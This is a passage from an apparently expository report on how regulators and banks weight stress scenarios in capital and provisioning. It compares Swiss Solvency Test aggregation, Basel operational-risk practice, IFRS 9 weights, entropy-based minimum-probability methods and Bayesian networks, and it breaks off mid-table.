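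| Curve fitted to past losses | Increase in probability, this scenario alone | Increase with all 16 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Loglogistic | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Burr | 1.7 times | 8.8 times |
| Generalised Pareto | 2.0 times | 10.0 times |
| Generalised beta | 4.1 times | 24.2 times |
| Lognormal | 2.8 times | 34.0 times |

The institution's losses and scenarios were the same in every row. The scenarios changed the model's results modestly or drastically, depending on a choice that the institution could not settle from its data.

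Dutta and Babbel conclude that the loglogistic curve is the best choice here because it needs the least adjustment, but that follows only if the scenarios are right. They acknowledge that a large increase has several possible explanations: the model of past losses may be wrong, the scenario may be nearly impossible for this institution, or the risk may be one it cannot sensibly cover with capital. The ratio alone does not show which explanation is correct.

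The method also needs data on many ordinary losses. Dutta and Babbel warn that results may become unstable if the number of scenarios exceeds 5% to 10% of the yearly number of losses, and that the method does not work with scenarios alone. It is therefore least useful for businesses where a bank has little data besides scenarios.

*A Theoretical Framework for Incorporating Scenarios into Operational Risk Modeling* (Ergashev, 2012) uses constrained estimation, which finds the curve that best fits the data among those that meet a stated condition. *Integrating Stress Scenarios into Risk Quantification Models* (Ergashev, Abdymomunov and Blei, 2014) extends the framework to market and credit risk. Other methods look for the smallest change to the distribution that makes it agree with the scenarios. All of these methods adjust a model to match a frequency that someone has already chosen.

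### How much the banks' answers differed

In 2008, the Basel Committee collected loss and scenario data from 121 banks in 17 countries. Of the 42 banks that used the Advanced Measurement Approach or were serious candidates for it, 31 used scenarios directly in their capital calculations. At the median bank in this group, scenarios accounted for 55% of operational risk capital, and the middle half of the group ranged from 33% to 84%. The median was 84% in Japan and 33% in North America.

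The Basel Committee also found that banks combined the information in many ways. Twelve of the 42 banks made separate calculations for scenarios and past losses. Twelve added individual scenarios to their loss data, a step that can go wrong if a bank ignores the scenarios' frequencies. Four based their models on scenarios alone. Banks could choose more than one answer. Some capped the losses they allowed into the model, which can greatly reduce capital when a few extreme events account for most of it.

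Controls on the workshops were weak. Only 14 of the 42 banks explicitly addressed motivational bias, the tendency to shade an estimate out of self-interest. One would have hoped for more, since a pessimistic estimate may raise a business unit's capital charge. Seventeen banks addressed overconfidence.

The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) reports the scenario estimates. The median bank's scenarios implied a loss of more than €88 million once in 100 years. For the middle half of banks, that figure ranged from €20 million to €362 million, but much of the difference could reflect the banks' size.

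The variation remains after adjusting for size. For each bank using the advanced approach, the Committee divided the yearly frequency of scenario losses of at least €100 million by the bank's assets. The middle half of banks ranged from 0.005 to 0.380 such losses a year per €1 trillion of assets. For a bank with €1 trillion of assets, that range runs from one loss in 200 years to one in about two and a half years.

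Some of this variation is probably real, because banks differ in their businesses and controls. An investment bank, for example, has more ways to lose €100 million quickly than a savings bank of the same size. But such differences can't easily explain a 76-fold gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Their capital varied much less. Operational risk capital was between 8.4% and 13.8% of gross income for the middle half of banks using the advanced approach. Scenarios were only one input to a bank's model, and the other parts can dampen their effect. Banks and supervisors may also have had a total in mind and adjusted the judgments until the model's result came near it, much as the Swiss supervisor planned to soften scenarios after seeing their effect on capital in 2005.

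The advanced banks also held less capital than the others, with a median of 10.8% of gross income compared with 12.8%, although they reported more large losses for their size. The Basel Committee thought their greater complexity and better record-keeping might explain some of the difference in losses. Still, lower capital despite more large losses is roughly what one would expect if banks adopted the approach partly to save capital.

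Some evidence supports the scenarios. The Committee found that large losses at the advanced banks were broadly as frequent in scenarios as in loss records. Per trillion euros of gross income, the median bank's scenarios implied 44 losses a year of at least €10 million, compared with 59 in the records. At the other banks, scenario losses of at least €1 million were more than three times as frequent as recorded ones. The advanced banks' work on scenarios may therefore have made theirs more realistic.

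However, this comparison uses medians across banks, so individual banks could still be badly wrong. It also stops at €10 million, well below the losses that determine capital at the 1-in-1,000 level. And most banks showed their experts the loss records beforehand, so some agreement was to be expected.

### A formula without scenarios

In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed replacing the Advanced Measurement Approach and three simpler methods with a single standardised one. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) blamed the advanced approach's complexity and the wide range of banks' models for making capital hard to compare and said they had "eroded confidence in risk-weighted capital ratios". This complaint about comparability would have applied even if some banks' scenario frequencies had been excellent.

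The Committee agreed the final version in December 2017. It starts from a measure of the bank's income, the business indicator. Capital is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion starts with €1.47 billion in capital.

The rules then multiply this amount, B, by a factor based on the bank's average yearly losses over ten years. Let C be 15 times that average. The factor is

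ln(e − 1 + (C/B)^0.8)

The factor equals 1 when C equals B, which for this bank means average losses of €98 million a year. If losses were twice as high, the factor would be 1.24 and capital would rise to about €1.82 billion. The formula does not use scenario analysis.

Canada has used the new approach since 2023, and the European Union and Switzerland since January 2025. Britain is due to start in January 2027, and American regulators first proposed a version in July 2023. The European Union has fixed the factor at 1 for every bank, as the framework allows. Two EU banks with the same business indicator therefore need the same operational risk capital, even if one loses ten times as much to fraud as the other.

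The best argument for the old approach is that its European replacement does not change a bank's capital requirement when the bank discovers or repairs a dangerous weakness in its payment system. The European Banking Federation's *EBF final response to the BCBS consultative* (2016) noted that the proposal relied on banks' past losses to make capital sensitive to risk. The European version has dropped even those.

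Dutta and Babbel argued before the withdrawal that banks had misused scenario data and that the data would improve with systematic use. They may be right. By the 2008 survey, banks had made progress in collecting loss data, and the Basel Committee expected their practices to converge further. But better workshops would mostly have improved consistency, without producing the centuries of data needed to tell a 1% probability from a 5% one.

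### Weighted scenarios for loan losses

IFRS 9 has applied since 2018 to most large banks outside the United States. It requires a bank to set aside money, called a provision, for loan losses it expects. For an ordinary loan, the provision covers possible defaults in the next 12 months. Once the loan has become significantly riskier, the provision covers possible defaults over the loan's remaining life. Higher provisions reduce profit and so generally reduce capital.

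The standard requires an unbiased average over a range of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Banks typically write three to five economic scenarios, estimate the provision that each would require, and take the weighted average:

provision = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₘLₘ

Here wⱼ is the weight of scenario j and Lⱼ is the provision if the bank gives that scenario all the weight. Because the result is an average, a scenario with a small weight has a modest effect on it. In the Swiss test, by contrast, a scenario with a weight of 0.5% can make up half of the tail that determines capital.

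HSBC and Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank unconnected with the Lloyd's insurance market, both use four scenarios. HSBC's standard weights and Lloyds' weights at the end of 2023 were very different:

| | Upside | Central | Downside | Severe downside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | 10% | 75% | 10% | 5% |
| Lloyds | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |

Suppose a loan book needs provisions of £800 million in the upside scenario, £1,000 million in the central one, £1,400 million in the downside and £3,000 million in the severe downside. With HSBC's weights, the provision is £1,120 million. With Lloyds' weights, it is £1,260 million, or 12.5% more. Putting all the weight on the severe downside gives £3,000 million, more than twice either figure.

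The banks may disagree less about the economy than these weights suggest. Each scenario has to represent a range of possible outcomes, and its weight is the probability of that range. A downside scenario with a weight of 30% should include many mild slowdowns, so it ought to be less severe than one with a weight of 10%. Each bank also writes its own scenarios, so comparing weights means little without the unemployment rates and house prices that go with them.

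A bank can change its outlook without changing its weights. During the pandemic, HSBC moved away from its standard weights for several countries, while Lloyds kept its 30-30-30-10 split and changed the scenarios. An outsider who looked only at the weights would have missed Lloyds' change of view.

This flexibility also makes it easy to manage earnings. In the example with HSBC's weights, moving five percentage points from the central scenario to the severe downside adds £100 million to the provision and reduces pre-tax profit by the same amount. A manager who wants smooth profits could make this change in a good year and reverse it in a bad one. A bank close to its minimum capital has a reason to keep the severe weight low every year.

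The direction of a change in the weights is a partial clue to whether a bank is smoothing its profits. An honest forecaster would usually put more weight on the downside when the outlook worsens, which lowers profits that are already falling, while a manager smoothing profits would put less. But readers can't tell from the published weights alone whether more downside weight during a boom is a hidden reserve or sensible caution about an overheated property market.

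Defenders of IFRS 9 can argue that it improved on the earlier standard, under which banks recognised a loan loss only once there was evidence that it had occurred. After the 2008 crisis, critics blamed that rule for provisions that came too late. Using several scenarios also corrects an underestimate. Loan losses rise more in a recession than they fall in a boom, so a provision based only on the central forecast is too small on average. In the example, that provision would be £1,000 million instead of £1,120 million.

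Large British banks also publish the provision they would need if each scenario had a weight of 100%. A reader who disagrees with the weights can therefore estimate the provision using different ones. The result is approximate, because changing the weights can also change which loans need lifetime provisions. In the Lloyds example, moving ten percentage points from the downside to the severe downside gives a provision of about £1,420 million. Outsiders could rarely do this for operational risk capital, because banks usually kept the scenarios and their frequencies confidential.

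## Can scenario weights be made consistent with the model and with each other?

A supervisor can combine any scenario weight with any loss distribution in the Swiss formula. The formula includes no check that the weight is consistent with the probability the insurer's model already gives the event, or with the weights of related scenarios. Damir Filipović, who helped develop the Swiss Solvency Test, and Mathieu Cambou later proposed a replacement for its scenario method. Other researchers use cause-and-effect diagrams to keep the probabilities of several events consistent.

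### Why scenarios raise capital even for cautious models

In their working paper *Scenario Aggregation*, Cambou and Filipović (2013) call the uniform shift of the loss distribution "too simplistic". They also object that the scenario loss is an average, although required capital depends on the tail. A scenario can cost an insurer money on average without ever causing one of its worst years. Their most serious objection is that adding scenarios raises the capital requirement for every insurer, however cautious its model already is.

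This complaint follows from a pair of bounds. Let L be the loss in a normal year and Z the independent extra loss from scenarios, which is zero in most years. Then

ES(L) + E[Z] ≤ ES(L + Z) ≤ ES(L) + ES(Z)

The lower bound replaces Z with its average, and removing uncertainty in this way can't increase expected shortfall. The upper bound holds because, at worst, L and Z have exactly the same bad years.

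For the example insurer, the scenario with a CHF 500 million loss and a 0.5% weight gives Z an average of CHF 2.5 million. In the worst 1% of draws, Z is CHF 500 million half the time and zero otherwise, so its expected shortfall is CHF 250 million. The new requirement must therefore be between CHF 269 million and CHF 516.5 million, and is actually CHF 395 million. These bounds are too wide to help much in setting capital, but the lower one proves the complaint, since capital rises whenever the scenarios have a positive average loss.

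That is a flaw where the model already covers the event, as it partly did for the market crashes that the Swiss supervisor aggregated anyway. But cautious assumptions about share prices do not protect an insurer against a pandemic that its model omits, so requiring more capital is right in that case.

Cambou and Filipović quote FINMA's guidance for the 2013 test, in which scenarios were meant to correct models that represent extreme events poorly, including the tendency of extremes to happen together. If that is the purpose, the supervisor should be able to state the condition a corrected model has to meet. Cambou and Filipović build their alternative on such a condition.

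### A minimum probability for each event

Haier and Pfeiffer had already suggested a suitable condition, a minimum probability for a specified outcome. A supervisor could require, for example, that every insurer's model assign at least a 1% probability to the ten-year Swiss interest rate being 0.5% or lower in a year's time. Insurers could otherwise use whatever distribution they liked. Haier and Pfeiffer valued this kind of rule because a third party, even a court, could check whether a model complied and would reach the same result as the supervisor.

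They also showed that adding shifted copies of a distribution can't always meet such a requirement. Suppose the supervisor wants at least a 10% chance that the rate ends the year between 0.5% and 0.6%, but an insurer's model gives every interval of that width at most a 5% chance. Shifting the distribution doesn't change that limit, so no mixture of shifted copies can give the interval more than a 5% chance.

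Supervisors usually care about everything beyond a threshold, and a large enough shift always works for that purpose. But the size of the shift depends on the insurer's starting model, so a single published list of scenarios can't guarantee that every insurer complies. An insurer that starts with a harsher model than another still has the harsher model after both add the same list. Haier and Pfeiffer thought different lists might be fairer, but a supervisor using them would find it very hard to show that it treats companies equally.

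Cambou and Filipović turn minimum probabilities into a way of adjusting the model. If the model meets all the minimums, the insurer leaves it alone. Otherwise, the insurer replaces it with the closest distribution that does meet them. The working paper mainly measures closeness by relative entropy:

D = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the original probability of outcome i, such as one simulated year, and qᵢ is its new probability. D is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise. The 2012 paper *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures* traces the reasoning to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Someone with only partial information should not choose a distribution that implies more than the information supports. Someone who already has a model should therefore stay as close to it as the new information allows.

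With a single event, one can find the closest distribution by hand. Let p be the model's probability of the event, c the supervisor's minimum and q the new probability. The insurer should multiply the probability of every outcome in the event by the same factor, q/p, and that of every other outcome by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Uneven changes within either group would increase D without helping to meet the requirement. D then depends only on q:

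D(q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The slope of D with respect to q is ln(q/p) − ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is zero at q = p and positive for any larger q. D therefore grows as q rises above p, so the insurer should raise q only as far as it must. It keeps q = p if p is at least c, and otherwise sets q = c.

Suppose the supervisor requires a probability of 0.5% for a loss above CHF 287.8 million, the example insurer's 99.8% quantile. The insurer's model gives such a loss a probability of 0.2%, or 20 of 10,000 simulated years. The insurer can meet the requirement without rerunning its model by counting each of those 20 years 2.5 times and each of the other 9,980 years 0.997 times.

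Half of the worst 1% of years now come from the event and have an average loss of CHF 317 million, while the other half average CHF 263 million. Expected shortfall therefore rises from CHF 266.5 million to about CHF 290 million, and the insurer still passes with its CHF 300 million of capital.

It would fail under the Swiss formula. The scenario loss for the same event would be CHF 317 million, and adding it with a weight of 0.5% would give an expected shortfall of about CHF 311 million. The Swiss figure is higher partly because the formula adds 0.5% to a model that already contains 0.2%, and partly because it adds the CHF 317 million to the normal year's result, which may itself be bad.

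The difference is clearer for a competitor with a standard deviation of CHF 111.7 million instead of CHF 100 million. Under its model, a loss above CHF 287.8 million already has a probability of 0.5%, so the minimum-probability method leaves its expected shortfall at CHF 298 million. The Swiss formula would raise it to about CHF 336 million.

### A scenario that lowers required capital

The working paper contains two case studies, and Cambou and Filipović revised them for the journal version. The second concerns an insurer with two risks, an interest rate change and natural catastrophes. Both follow normal distributions with mean zero, with variances of 1 for interest rates and 4 for catastrophes and a correlation of −0.5. Reinsurance caps the catastrophe loss at 5, and the gain from either risk can't exceed 1. The supervisor sets two scenarios:

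- Both risks cause a loss of at least 1. The model gives this a probability of 1.2%.
- Interest rates move by more than 2 in the insurer's favour. The model gives this a probability of 2.3%.

The insurer still loses 1.32 on average when the favourable rate move occurs, because the move tends to coincide with catastrophes. But the total loss can't exceed 4 in this scenario, since a catastrophe costs at most 5 and the rate move earns 1. Losses in the insurer's worst 1% of years start just above 4, so none of those years can occur in this scenario.

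Cambou (2016), in *Essays on Capital Calculation in Insurance*, a thesis that includes the accepted text of the journal article, gives these results for expected shortfall:

| Supervisor's probability | Swiss aggregation | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 4% for losses on both risks | 5.61 | 4.67 |
| 4% for the favourable rate move | 4.62 | 4.30 |

For a scenario that can't cause a very bad year, the Swiss formula raises capital and the alternative slightly lowers it. It does so even though the supervisor has asked for a loss-making event to be more common, because probabilities must add up to 100%. Raising this event's probability from 2.3% to 4% makes every other kind of year rarer, including the worst ones. A supervisor who did not intend that could set a separate minimum for the worst years.

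The Swiss formula can also be too lenient by the supervisor's own standard, as in the first case study. An insurer's losses follow a normal distribution with a variance of 3, and the supervisor wants losses above 5.35, the model's 99.9% quantile, to have a probability of 1%. After Swiss aggregation, the 99% value at risk is only 4.80, so losses above 5.35 still have a probability below 1%. Yet the formula overstates expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst years, at 6.27 compared with 5.88.

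### Where the smallest change is not enough

In the example above, the event became more frequent, but its average loss stayed at CHF 317 million. To represent a pandemic that costs CHF 500 million, the supervisor would need to add a requirement on the average loss. If it required the years with losses beyond CHF 287.8 million to cost CHF 500 million on average, the closest distribution would have an expected shortfall of about CHF 381 million. The insurer could not reach that CHF 500 million average by reweighting its 10,000 simulated years, because the worst of them would typically cost only about CHF 385 million.

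The difficulty is worse if the model leaves the event out. Multiplying a probability of zero can't raise it to 0.5%, so no solution exists. The journal version, *Model Uncertainty And Scenario Aggregation* (Cambou and Filipović, 2017), recommends that the supervisor reject such a model until the insurer has recalibrated it to include the event. This is reasonable, but pandemics and terrorism received weights in 2006 precisely because the standard model omitted them. The method therefore helps least with risks the model doesn't already describe.

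The journal version also has a fallback, which puts a small probability directly on one chosen outcome. For the example insurer, about 0.3% is enough to raise the event's probability from 0.2% to 0.5%. Expected shortfall then depends heavily on which outcome is chosen. It would be CHF 285 million if that outcome costs CHF 300 million, CHF 345 million if it costs CHF 500 million, and CHF 495 million if it costs CHF 1,000 million. All three choices satisfy the supervisor's minimum. Cambou thinks this dependence may be undesirable in regulation.

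Haier and Pfeiffer favor the same technique because it meets the supervisor's minimum whatever model the insurer starts with. In their version, the supervisor sets the interest rates and share prices, and each insurer calculates what they would cost it. This stops an insurer from choosing an outcome that would cost it little, but the supervisor still has to decide how severe the outcome should be.

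An insurer might also redesign its model to meet the minimum with less capital. The method minimises the change in probabilities, which is not the same as minimising the increase in capital, although *How Scenario Aggregation Can Improve Risk Management* (Filipović and Cambou, 2015) states that it keeps any increase to the minimum needed. If the example insurer's model put the whole 0.5% on a loss of exactly CHF 287.8 million and none on anything larger, it would meet the requirement with an expected shortfall of about CHF 275 million instead of CHF 290 million.

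The journal version acknowledges that an insurer could remove the most extreme losses from its model in this way, but replies that insurers also use their models for pricing and other business, and that validators check them. This offers some protection, but less for very rare events, because a model without the most extreme losses could price ordinary policies well for many years.

### Overlapping events and long lists

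The Swiss formula assumes that at most one scenario happens in a year. Under the minimum-probability method, a year in which two events happen counts towards both minimums. The supervisor can therefore set requirements for overlapping events, such as a fall in share prices and a pandemic that includes such a fall.

Every measure of closeness that Cambou and Filipović consider gives the same answer for a single event, or for several that never coincide, but the choice of measure matters when events overlap. Suppose a model gives each of two events an annual probability of 0.2%, including 0.05% for both together, and the supervisor requires at least 0.5% for each. The two events then happen together about once in 500 years under relative entropy, and about once in 590 years under a measure based on squared differences. The gap is small here, but the supervisor's minimums don't determine which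 figure to use.

Scenarios can also conflict depending on how a supervisor words the instructions. Haier and Pfeiffer point out that adding two scenarios at once can give a different result from adding one and then the other. With shifted distributions, both losses can occur in the same year only if the scenarios are added one after the other.

A long enough list of minimum probabilities replaces the insurer's model. If the supervisor requires at least 0.5% for an event and at least 99.5% for its absence, the event's probability has to be exactly 0.5%. In the journal version, Cambou and Filipović prove that if the supervisor takes all its minimums from its own model and keeps adding events in this way, the insurer's adjusted distribution approaches the supervisor's. They describe this as a way to balance a company's own model against a common standard. It also allows a supervisor to impose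 its whole view gradually, through minimums that each look reasonable.

The choice of risk measure affects how stable the results are. Cambou and Filipović prove that, under mild conditions, small adjustments to a distribution change expected shortfall only slightly. Value at risk can jump because, with 10,000 simulated years, it is the loss in one particular year. A slight reweighting can move it to the next worse year, where the loss might be much larger. This is a point in favour of expected shortfall, the Swiss measure, if supervisors plan to revise their minimums regularly.

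### Views held with less than full confidence

Attilio Meucci developed a broader version of the same idea for investors, which he calls entropy pooling (*Fully Flexible Views*, 2010). An investor starts with a model of the market, states views that may contradict it, and finds the distribution that satisfies those views with the least entropy relative to the model. The views can concern averages, medians, volatilities, correlations or the tail. They can also be rankings, such as an expectation that one share will do better than another. As in the insurance example, the investor keeps the original simulations and changes only their probabilities, and so does not have to reprice complicated securities.

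Meucci then adds a number for confidence. If k is the investor's confidence in the views, the final distribution is

(1 − k) × original model + k × adjusted model

If the example insurer has 50% confidence in the supervisor's 0.5%, the probability of a loss above CHF 287.8 million becomes 0.35%, halfway between 0.2% and 0.5%, and expected shortfall is about CHF 279 million. Expected shortfall is CHF 290 million with full confidence and CHF 266.5 million with none.

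Meucci suggests that the formula can also represent a market crash, by giving a small k to a distribution with high volatility and high correlations. k is then a scenario weight, which the investor still has to choose, and the result is the same kind of mixture that Berkowitz proposed in 1999. Its advantage over the Swiss shift is that the crash can have its own pattern of risks.

When several people state views, Meucci recommends giving more weight to those with a longer and better record. That is practical for fund managers who make forecasts every month, but nobody has a long record of comparable forecasts for a pandemic or a terrorist attack.

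Dey, Juneja and Murthy (2014), in *Incorporating Views on Marginal Distributions in the Calibration of Risk Models*, let an expert specify the whole distribution of a quantity, including its tail. In their portfolio application, the view that a portfolio has heavy-tailed losses also produces fatter tails for the individual securities in it. Specifying the whole distribution can change the average loss within an event, which reweighting the event alone leaves unchanged. But it is hard for an expert to provide a complete distribution when it covers events that hardly anyone has observed.

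A supervisor could also avoid choosing among models by keeping several and using the worst case across them. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (2022) compares two ways to do this. A firm can calculate its risk under every model and take the highest figure, or it can build a single cautious distribution from all the models and calculate its risk from that. Neither method requires a probability for each model, but someone has to decide which models are credible enough to include, and one extreme model can determine the result.

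### Building a joint probability from causes

Entropy methods need a minimum probability for each event, and people find it hard to state one for a combination such as a credit crisis, a share crash and a property slump in the same year. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, breaks the question into easier ones. Someone estimates each event's probability under every combination of its direct causes, and multiplying these estimates gives the probability of any combination of events.

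Georgescu and Sales give an example with three market shocks. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, widen sharply. This causes a fall in share prices, and the two together push down commercial property prices. Each shock is severe enough to happen in only one year out of ten. Using rounded figures, the probability of all three is

P(spreads) × P(shares, given spreads) × P(property, given spreads and shares)

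= 10% × 50% × 54% = 2.7%

If the shocks were independent, the probability of all three occurring together would be 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. In the network, each shock makes the others more probable, so the combination is 27 times as likely.

The 2.7% also helps with the puzzle Georgescu and Sales raised about stress losses larger than required capital. Suppose these three shocks would cost an insurer more than its 99.5% value at risk, and worse shocks would cost it even more. Losses above required capital would then happen in at least 2.7% of years, although the capital model gives them a probability of 0.5%. The capital model and the stress test would therefore be inconsistent, and the insurer could not dismiss the stress as too extreme.

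People can also reason backwards through the network. Share prices crash in 10% of years, and in about 5% of years they crash and spreads also widen. If share prices crash, the probability that spreads have also widened is therefore 5%/10%, or about 50%, up from 10% beforehand.

Georgescu and Sales think that managers without mathematical training can challenge these numbers more easily than a correlation. For example, a manager might recall that two of the last three share crashes came with large falls in property prices and suggest a probability of two in three. If that figure also applies when spreads have widened, the joint probability rises from 2.7% to 3.3%. Three crashes are very little evidence, but the manager knows which number to dispute and can see how much changing it affects the joint probability.

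A network can also reveal estimates that can't all be true. Suppose an expert says that spreads widen sharply in 10% of years, that 80% of these episodes cause a share crash, and that share crashes happen in only 5% of years. The first two estimates imply crashes in at least 8% of years, so the expert has to revise at least one of the three, but the contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong.

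The Swiss scenarios of 2006 would have benefited from this kind of analysis. The supervisor gave a pandemic a weight of 1% and financial distress a weight of 0.5%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.005% of years. If a pandemic instead had a 10% chance of causing financial distress, they would coincide in 0.1% of years, which is the weight the supervisor gave to global deflation. The 10% is only an illustration, but the supervisor's rule of one scenario a year implied that this chance was zero.

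Georgescu and Sales take their conditional probabilities from the correlations in Solvency II, assuming that the risks jointly follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a one-in-ten shock to one risk comes with an equally rare shock to the other about half the time if their correlation is 75%, and about a third of the time if it is 50%. This makes the stress test consistent with the capital formula, but it also carries over the formula's mistakes. EIOPA chose those correlations partly to correct for errors in its square-root formula, so they may not describe how markets actually move together. Because the stress test relies on the correlations, it can't provide independent evidence that they are right.

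Rebonato's diagrams of cause and effect are also Bayesian networks, but they do not start from a table of correlations. In *A Financially Justifiable and Practical Implementable Approach to Coherent Stress Testing*, Rebonato recommends them partly because users can test how sensitive the results are to their estimates.

A network also reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, but if no event has more than two direct causes, at most 40 conditional probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of every combination. They are enough only if the diagram is right, since each missing arrow is an assumption that two events have no direct connection.

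Rebonato also wants the stressed model to return smoothly to the usual volatilities and correlations as the probability of the stress falls to zero. The Swiss mixture meets this condition because a scenario with a tiny weight barely changes the distribution. Cambou and Filipović's method returns to the original model sooner, once the required minimum probability of the event falls to its probability under that model.

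Much of Rebonato's work concerns the size of the loss. A scenario might specify movements in about ten variables, while a very large bank depends on around 100,000 prices. He estimates the remaining movements from their usual relationship to those in the scenario, and uses asset pricing theory to exclude combinations that would offer large riskless profits. This makes a scenario loss more credible. He explicitly takes no position on how the user obtained the probabilities.

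### The judgments that remain

| Method | What the calculation provides | What someone must still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss aggregation | A combined loss distribution | The weight and loss for each scenario |
| Smallest change to the model | The closest distribution that meets the minimums | The events, their minimum probabilities and, if events overlap, the measure of closeness |
| Probability on a chosen outcome | A distribution that meets the minimums even if the model omits the event | The same events and minimums, plus the exact outcome |
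| Entropy pooling | New probabilities for existing simulations | The views and the confidence in them |
| Bayesian network | The probability of each combination of events | The arrows, the probability of each initial cause and the conditional probabilities |

Every method in the table except the Bayesian network also starts from an insurer's or investor's existing model. A supervisor could use the methods together, estimating the probability of a combined crisis with a network and then requiring insurers to give the crisis at least that probability. An error in one of the network's estimates would then affect the capital of every insurer whose own model gives the crisis less than the minimum probability.

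A set of weights can also be consistent and still be wrong. For the example insurer, a supervisor could require a minimum probability of 0.5% or 1% for losses above CHF 287.8 million. Either minimum produces a valid distribution that is as close to the original model as the requirement allows. Expected shortfall is CHF 290 million with the 0.5% minimum and CHF 317 million with the 1% minimum, so the insurer has enough capital under the first but not the second. The supervisor cannot choose between the two probabilities on mathematical grounds.

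## Can a scenario weight be checked, and what can be done when it cannot?

A supervisor who can't choose between 0.5% and 1% on mathematical grounds could try to use past events, but would need to decide which events to count. The Swiss table of 2006 gave the pandemic scenario a yearly weight of 1%. That figure could refer to the exact scenario in the supervisor's document, to any pandemic, or to any loss at least as large as the scenario's, and these have very different probabilities.

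### Which event has the probability?

In the pandemic scenario, influenza kills 42,000 people in Switzerland, tourism shares lose half their value and pharmaceutical shares gain a quarter. This has almost no chance of happening exactly as described, because each added detail rules out some of the ways a pandemic could unfold. Cambou and Filipović doubt that an insurer can determine the probability of one exact outcome like this at all.

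*Evaluation of Scenarios* (2006), a draft by the Federal Office of Private Insurance (FOPI), treats a scenario as representing a class of possible events. The scenario's weight is the probability that some event in the class happens. FOPI wanted scenarios to be unlikely but not too unlikely, and expected probabilities between 0.1% and 2%.

The draft doesn't explain how wide a class should be. Counting all three influenza pandemics of the 20th century suggests a weight of about 3%, while counting only that of 1918–19, by far the deadliest, suggests 1%.

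The choice greatly affects capital. The example insurer's ordinary losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of CHF 100 million. Suppose a severe pandemic happens in 1% of years and costs the insurer CHF 500 million, and a mild one happens in 2% of years and costs CHF 50 million. The average pandemic then costs CHF 200 million.

| What counts as the scenario | Weight | Scenario loss (CHF million) | Expected shortfall (CHF million) |
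|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemics only | 1% | 500 | 503 |
| All pandemics, at their average loss | 3% | 200 | 323 |
| All pandemics, at the severe loss | 3% | 500 | 609 |

The top row is almost exactly right, since adding the mild pandemics as a second scenario raises expected shortfall by less than CHF 1 million. The middle row uses the probability of the class and the average loss, exactly as the supervisor defines them, and the result is far too low. The bottom row shows an easy mistake, in which an analyst takes the frequency from a list of all known pandemics and the loss from an account of the worst one.

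The European 1-in-200 label refers to a loss at least as large as a stated amount. In this example, severe pandemics occur in 1% of years, but the rest of the insurer's business makes a gain in half of those years, so the insurer loses more than CHF 500 million in only 0.5% of years. The same beliefs about pandemics can therefore justify a weight of 3%, 1%, 0.5% or practically zero.

The weight can also be a long-run average or a probability for the coming year. In article 43 of its ordinance, the Federal Council refers to the next 12 months. The difference hardly matters for an explosion in a chemical factory, but in February 2020 a long-run average of 1% would have been a poor estimate of the probability of a pandemic in the following year. Cambou and Filipović argue that scenarios should be adapted in periods of distress. This would make the weights more accurate but increase capital requirements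 when insurers find it hardest to raise capital.

### How much the weight matters

The next table keeps the scenario loss at CHF 500 million and changes only the weight. Amounts are in millions of francs.

| Weight | Share of the worst 1% of years that contain the scenario | Expected shortfall | 99% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 267 | 233 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 293 | 237 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 395 | 257 |
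| 1% | 95% | 503 | 331 |
| 2% | 100% | 580 | 500 |
| 10% | 100% | 675 | 628 |

For scenario weights below 1%, expected shortfall rises almost linearly with the weight. Among 10,000 simulated years, each additional scenario year enters the worst 100 and pushes out the mildest of them. At first, a loss of about CHF 500 million replaces one of about CHF 235 million, which raises the average of the worst 100 by CHF 2.65 million. Ten more scenario years, or another 0.1% of weight, therefore add about CHF 26 million.

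The exact slope is

(E[(L + ℓ − q)⁺] − E[(L − q)⁺]) / α

Here L is the loss in a normal year, ℓ the scenario loss, q the value at risk and α the tail probability of 1%. The superscript plus means that negative values count as zero. For a large scenario loss, the slope is roughly (ℓ − q)/α. The slope falls as the weight rises, because q rises and the year that drops out of the tail is therefore a worse one. Another 0.1% of weight adds about CHF 24 million when the weight is 0.5%, and CHF 17 million when it is 1%.

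When the scenario's weight is above 1%, the worst 100 years are all scenario years, and any further scenario year can only enter that group by replacing another. At a weight of 10%, there are 1,000 scenario years, and the worst 100 are those in which the insurer's other business also did badly. Raising the weight from 2% to 10% adds CHF 96 million, which is less than raising it from 0.5% to 1% adds.

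Value at risk barely changes until the weight gets close to the tail probability, then rises steeply, nearly doubling between weights of 0.5% and 2%. Either measure depends heavily on whether a disaster happens once in 100 years or once in 1,000, but little on whether it happens once in 10 years or once in 50. Every fixed weight in the 2006 table is between 0.1% and 1%. As the weight increases from 0.1% to 2%, the range in FOPI's draft, the insurer's expected shortfall rises from CHF 293 million to CHF 580 million.

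### How long a check would take

Suppose one person believes the weight should be 0.5% and another believes 1%. A year without the event has a probability of 99.5% according to the first and 99% according to the second, so each quiet year favours the first very slightly. For the evidence to favour 0.5% by 20 to 1, the number of quiet years, n, has to satisfy

(0.995 / 0.99)ⁿ = 20

n = ln 20 / ln(0.995 / 0.99) ≈ 595

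The 20 years since the 2006 table favour 0.5% by only 1.1 to 1 if the event has not happened.

Even 595 years is optimistic, because it assumes that no event occurs, and the chance of that is only 5% if the true probability is 0.5% a year. Each event doubles the odds in favour of 1%, and it takes about 138 years without an event to reverse that doubling. If 0.5% is correct, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take about 1,940 years at the average rate at which evidence accumulates.

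Larger disagreements are easier to settle:

| Rival weights | Quiet years needed to favour the lower one by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
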